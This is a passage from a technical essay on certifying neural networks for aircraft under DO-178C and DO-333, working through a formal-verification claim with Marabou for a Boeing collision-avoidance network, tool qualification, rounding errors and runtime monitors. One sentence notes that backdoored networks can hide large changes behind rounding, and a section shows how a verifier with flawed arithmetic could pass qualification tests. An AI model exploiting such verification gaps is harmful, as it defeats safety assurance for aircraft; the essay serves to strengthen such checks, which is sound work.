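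Airbus has more useful results for a network with numerical inputs. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) studies research prototypes that estimate 81 stresses in an aircraft's structure from 216 loads. When every load changes by up to 5%, no estimate may change by more than 5% (or by more than 1, if the estimate is 10 or less). For one network, a quick search for counterexamples found violations at 442 of 1,000 test points. Linear bounds then verified 554 points, and a complete verifier proved the remaining four. Using the complete verifier alone would have taken 16 times as long. Every point was resolved, but a network that fails at 44% of them is far from earning credit.

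Kouvaros (2023) has since extended verification methods to a larger network, with millions of parameters, that finds key points in images to estimate an aircraft's pose. But certification credit claims still look most promising for small networks with a few numerical inputs. Cofer thinks such networks could be approved even at level A, but that vision networks can't yet meet the required objectives.

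### The objective and the formal requirement

Suppose that the Boeing system is at level C, the highest level that the draft joint standard covers. (A real collision avoidance function might well be higher.) The applicant has to name an objective, and the closest match in DO-178C is that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level requirements. The trained network, meaning its layers and weights, takes the place of the low-level requirements, since a programmer can write code directly from it. The high-level requirement is:

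> When an intruder within 2,750 metres is alongside and flying in the same direction, the system shall not command a turn towards it.

The applicant claims credit for compliance with this one requirement. The claim does not cover keeping the minimum separation or returning to the route.

Next, an engineer formalises the requirement. If the intruder is on the right, the acceptable outputs are turn rates of zero or below, because positive values mean a right turn. (An intruder on the left needs a separate query.) The network's last step applies the function tanh, which Marabou did not support, so the team removed it and adjusted the limits. Since tanh doesn't change a number's sign, the requirement becomes *z* ≤ 0, where *z* is the value before tanh. But a turn rate of at most 1.5 degrees per second means that tanh(*z*) ≤ 0.5, so *z* ≤ 0.5493..., and the engineer has to round this limit down,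 because rounding it up would make the formal requirement weaker than the English one.

Defining the input set takes more judgement. "Alongside" might become any angle between 60 and 120 degrees, and "in the same direction" a heading difference of at most five degrees. Someone has to confirm that these ranges include everything the requirement's author meant.

The engineer can also get the units wrong, because the network takes distances scaled to between 0 and 1. If the full scale is 20,000 metres, 2,750 metres becomes 0.1375. If they use that figure but the flight software scales distances by 10,000 metres, the proof covers only intruders within 1,375 metres.

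Some inputs also depend on one another. In the Boeing network, the distance from the planned route equals the distance from the starting point multiplied by the sine of the angle to the goal. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so the team fixed this angle in each query. That is fine for finding counterexamples, but a proof obtained this way covers only that exact angle. An applicant could cover a range of angles with a linear overestimate. Between 0 and 1 degree the sine lies between 0 and 0.0175, so

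0 ≤ *distance from route* ≤ 0.0175 · *distance from start*

includes every real combination, along with some impossible ones. Liu's convex hull would be another way to handle linked inputs. But the hull depends on having enough data, whereas this inequality follows from geometry.

### The method and its assumptions

The applicant can justify Marabou's method with published papers and the soundness argument given earlier, which holds for exact arithmetic. The applicant also has to list and support the assumptions.

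| Assumption | Possible support |
|---|---|
| The inputs lie in the region that the proof covers | Enlarge the region by the largest sensor error, and have the flight software reject values outside the allowed ranges |
| Rounding on the flight computer changes *z* by less than 0.01 | An error analysis, with the limit in the query tightened to *z* ≤ −0.01 |
| The network file describes the network that will fly | Compare every weight in the file with the flight code |

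Under the tighter limit, the applicant must prove that the ownship always turns away at 0.03 degrees per second or faster, which is slightly faster than required. If the proof fails at this limit, the applicant needs a smaller error bound or a better network.

The assumption about the file matters because the team had to export the weights from the training software into a format that Marabou reads. An exporter that kept only six digits of each weight would produce a slightly different network.

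### The qualification level and the tool requirements

The applicant uses the proof in place of a review of the network against the requirement and keeps all the simulation and flight tests. Criterion 3 therefore applies, and Marabou needs TQL-5. (At level C, dropping the tests for this requirement wouldn't change that.)

The tool operational requirements (TOR) might include these four lines:

| Requirement | Test |
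|---|---|
| If any input in the region breaks the output limit, the tool shall not answer "verified" | Run networks with known violations, some of them in a corner or a very small part of the region |
| The tool shall analyse the network in the file, and reject a file with an unsupported operation | Compare the tool's outputs at sample inputs with those of another program, and load a file that still contains tanh |
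| The tool's own rounding shall not cause a false "verified" | Run networks whose exact output exceeds the limit by less than an ordinary rounding error |
| If the tool runs out of time or memory, it shall answer "unknown" | Give it a hard query and a one-second limit |

The minimum-distance counterexamples are good test material. They come from a realistic network, and testers can confirm them without trusting Marabou.

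### How flawed arithmetic could pass the tests

Suppose the applicant leaves out the line about rounding and uses a verifier that rounds every result to the nearest 32-bit number. Consider a network that computes

*z* = (*x* + 2⁻³⁰) − 1, with *x* between 0 and 1.

The largest value of *z* is 2⁻³⁰, about a billionth, so the claim that *z* ≤ 0 is false. But 1 + 2⁻³⁰ rounds to 1 in this format, so the verifier computes an upper bound of exactly 0 and returns "verified".

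The remaining tests would probably not reveal this. Testers usually plant a fault by deleting a signal or reversing a weight, which might move the output by 0.1 or more. The verifier could detect hundreds of such faults, meet its TOR as written and qualify at TQL-5.

DO-333's definition of soundness makes no exception for small errors, even an excess of a billionth, which wouldn't endanger an aircraft. The backdoored networks described earlier also show that rounding can hide large changes.

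The DO-333 objective that the method be correctly defined and justified, including its soundness, should expose the flaw. An accurate description of this verifier's method would say that it rounds its bounds to the nearest representable number, and the example proves that method unsound. But if the applicant describes only the textbook method, which uses exact arithmetic, the objective doesn't expose the flaw. The rounding then looks like an implementation detail to be handled by tool qualification, and the tests miss it.

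The objective on assumptions gives the authority another chance to notice the rounding problem, because the applicant would have to list "all calculations are exact" as an assumption and couldn't justify it. A reviewer validating the TOR might also ask why they don't mention rounding. An authority that wants to rely on a network verifier should therefore insist on a description of the method that includes its arithmetic.

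### From the trained network to the flight code

A network of this size has 4,801 weights and biases. The flight code needs little more than a table of these numbers and a few loops that compute 129 weighted sums. A reviewer could check the loops by hand, and a script could compare the table with the file that Marabou read.

The applicant also has to show that rounding on the flight computer stays within the allowance of 0.01. The earlier formula for sums in any order gives a rough estimate. Suppose that the absolute values of the weights in each unit add up to at most 10, and that the absolute values of the products of weights and inputs do too. With 32-bit numbers, the error is then at most about 0.000005 after the first hidden layer. Later layers multiply the errors they receive by their weights and add their own, so the limit grows to about 0.0001 after the second hidden layer and 0.001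 at the output, which is a tenth of the allowance. A network with much larger weights could exceed the allowance, and the applicant would need 64-bit numbers or a wider margin.

The compiler still has to preserve the order and precision of arithmetic operations that the analysis assumes, or at least keep the results within the analysis's error bound. The applicant could trace the object code to the source, which should be manageable for so few loops, and compare the target computer's outputs with those of a reference program on a large set of inputs. The applicant could also verify the network as floating-point code from the start, which is the subject of *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

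### Qualifying a proof checker instead

The applicant could have Marabou produce a proof with each "verified" answer and qualify only the program that checks the proofs. The Boeing network has 128 ReLU units, slightly fewer than the 137 in the largest network for which Desmartin and colleagues checked proofs with their Imandra checker. That checker could therefore probably handle the Boeing network's proofs, provided they didn't need too many splits.

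| | Qualify the verifier | Qualify the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at TQL-5 | Networks with known answers, which are hard to obtain for difficult queries | Valid proofs, and the same proofs with a branch removed or the wrong network attached |
| A new version of the verifier | Repeat at least part of the qualification | No change, if the proof format stays the same |
| Rounding errors in the verifier | May cause a false "verified" | Cause the checker to reject the proof, if it computes exactly |

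An exact checker would save little paperwork at level C, because TQL-5 requires nothing from the developers of either program. But it would catch errors caused by the flawed arithmetic. In the example above, *z* can exceed 0, so no choice of multipliers gives a contradiction, and the checker would reject any proof the verifier produced.

For this network, qualifying the checker seems better even at TQL-5, although the other steps of the claim stay the same.

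### When ten regions remain unknown

Suppose an engineer divides the input set into 100 regions, and Marabou verifies 90 of them but times out on the other 10. The 90 proofs are still valid, because each covers every input in its region. The applicant can claim that the proofs replace the review for those 90 regions, but not that the network complies with the whole requirement.

Calling the requirement "90% verified" would also be misleading. An aircraft may spend far more time in some regions than in others. The unknown regions are also probably not a random sample, since verifiers tend to be inconclusive where the output is close to the limit, which is where a violation is most likely.

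The engineer could start by dividing the unknown regions further. If each of the ten is split into eight and Marabou verifies 70 of the resulting 80, the unknown part shrinks from 10% of the input set to 1.25%. The applicant can then review and test the rest in the ordinary way. This meets the objective with a mixture of evidence, as DO-333 allows, but the tests only sample the regions where the network's behavior is most in doubt.

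A safer solution is not to use the network in those regions. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project that did this for part of ACAS Xu, whose original design is a huge table of advice. The designers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check whether the network's advice matched the table's throughout each one. If the verifiers couldn't confirm a box, the designers stored the table's advice for it. In flight, the software uses the stored advice if the input falls in one of these boxes, and runs the network otherwise. The stored boxes took up at most 162 kilobytes, compared with more than 100 megabytes for the network.

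Christensen and colleagues built their own version for simplified collision avoidance systems. Their recommended networks match at least 97% of the original table's entries, and a small table corrects the rest. But they compared the networks with the original table only at grid points. Like the endpoint checker, this comparison can't exclude an error between the points, so the guarantee holds in flight only if the software first rounds every input to a grid point.

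The Boeing network has no table of correct answers to use as a backup, but Cofer's slides show that the flight-test system had a conventional backup planner and a monitor that could switch to it. If the monitor switches whenever the inputs enter one of the ten regions, and the backup never turns towards the intruder there, the requirement holds in all 100 regions. The monitor and the backup are ordinary software, which DO-178C already covers. To allow for rounding at the edges, the engineer should make the ten regions slightly larger in the monitor than in the queries.

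### Whether the precedent transfers

DO-333 already allows both limitations that make this claim look modest. An "unknown" from Marabou is no worse than an inconclusive result from Astrée, and an applicant may use proof for a single objective and reviews and tests for the rest. A trained ReLU network is also easier to analyse than a C program in some ways, because it has no pointers, runs a fixed number of steps, and has a precise meaning once the arithmetic is specified.

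The claim's weakest step is probably using the network as its own low-level requirements. Nobody can look at one of the 4,801 numbers and say what it is for. Durand, Dubois and Moss explain in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that this prevents the two-way tracing between requirements and code that DO-178C expects.

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel give a partial answer. For a level D system that reads runway signs, they treated the training data as the model's requirements and reviewed it for accuracy, consistency and compliance with the higher-level requirements. Reviewers can at least read such data, but a set of examples doesn't specify how the model should behave on inputs between them, so it can't replace the formal property that a verifier proves. ACAS Xu is in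 a better position because its table can serve as a nearly complete set of requirements.

For the Boeing network, the applicant can reply that compliance doesn't require each weight to have a meaning, because the verifier compares the whole network's behaviour with the requirement. This seems right for compliance, but it doesn't satisfy the separate objective on tracing, for which the applicant would have to agree on an alternative with the authority.

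Critics can also point out that most published proofs concern local robustness, which aircraft requirements seldom specify. Each proof covers only a small region around one sample point. If each of eight inputs runs from 0 to 1, a box that extends 0.02 to either side of the point fills less than one part in 100 billion of the input space. Even a counterexample may not be an error. In the Boeing landing system, a large change to the other vehicle's position or speed can turn a collision into a safe landing, and Kouvaros and colleagues suspect this explains why some decisions changed.

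However, local stability is sometimes a real requirement. Airbus's structural experts helped set the limits for the stress estimates, because similar loads should cause similar stresses. The worked claim also avoids the problem, since its input set comes from the requirement and not from sample points. Proofs about whole encounters are also possible, at least for small networks. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) covers five ACAS Xu networks and the logic that switches between them, and reports guaranteed safety in every scenario proposed.

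Another objection is that verification doesn't scale. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls exact methods intractable beyond a few thousand neurons and cites their need for access to the weights as a drawback. Incomplete methods can handle larger networks, but the 12 images on which Venus timed out show that the concern about scale is justified for vision. Access to the weights is no obstacle for an applicant, who needs them to build the flight software anyway.

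Durand and colleagues prefer to estimate the probability of failure statistically. In their example, a level C function that detects runways may fail once in 10,000 approaches. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence by plain random testing would take about 30,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible in simulation. Statistical testing is more realistic than a proof for an image network, but it can't rule out a rare dangerous input, which a proof could do for a small network.

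The analogy is least clear for the conditions with which DO-333 replaces structural coverage.

| DO-333 condition | What it would mean for a network |
|---|---|
| The analysis fully covers each requirement | The proofs cover the whole input set, and the applicant has verified their assumptions |
| The set of requirements is complete | Every possible encounter has a required response, which six encounters don't come close to providing |
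| There is no unintended data flow | In a typical network every output depends on every input, so the usual check has nothing to find |
| There is no dead or deactivated code | No direct counterpart, although a unit that never switches on in the proved region might do so outside it |

Applicants can adapt the data flow condition by limiting how much each input may affect the output. Kouvaros and colleagues did something similar when they varied one input at a time in the landing system. Changing the other vehicle's speed could reverse three of 50 decisions, while changing any other single input could reverse only one.

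Supporters of the proof can reply that testing is no better. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can achieve 100% structural coverage of a network. Full coverage therefore provides almost no evidence that a network lacks unintended behaviour, whereas a proof rules out, for every input in a region, the behaviour that its property forbids.

This reply works only where a requirement exists. If no requirement mentions an intruder that climbs from below, neither the proofs nor the coverage figures will reveal the omission. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposes limiting the damage with a monitor that detects unsafe behaviour in flight and switches to a safe alternative. The monitor doesn't need a requirement for every encounter, but its designers have to define "unsafe" broadly enough to include encounters nobody thought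 of.
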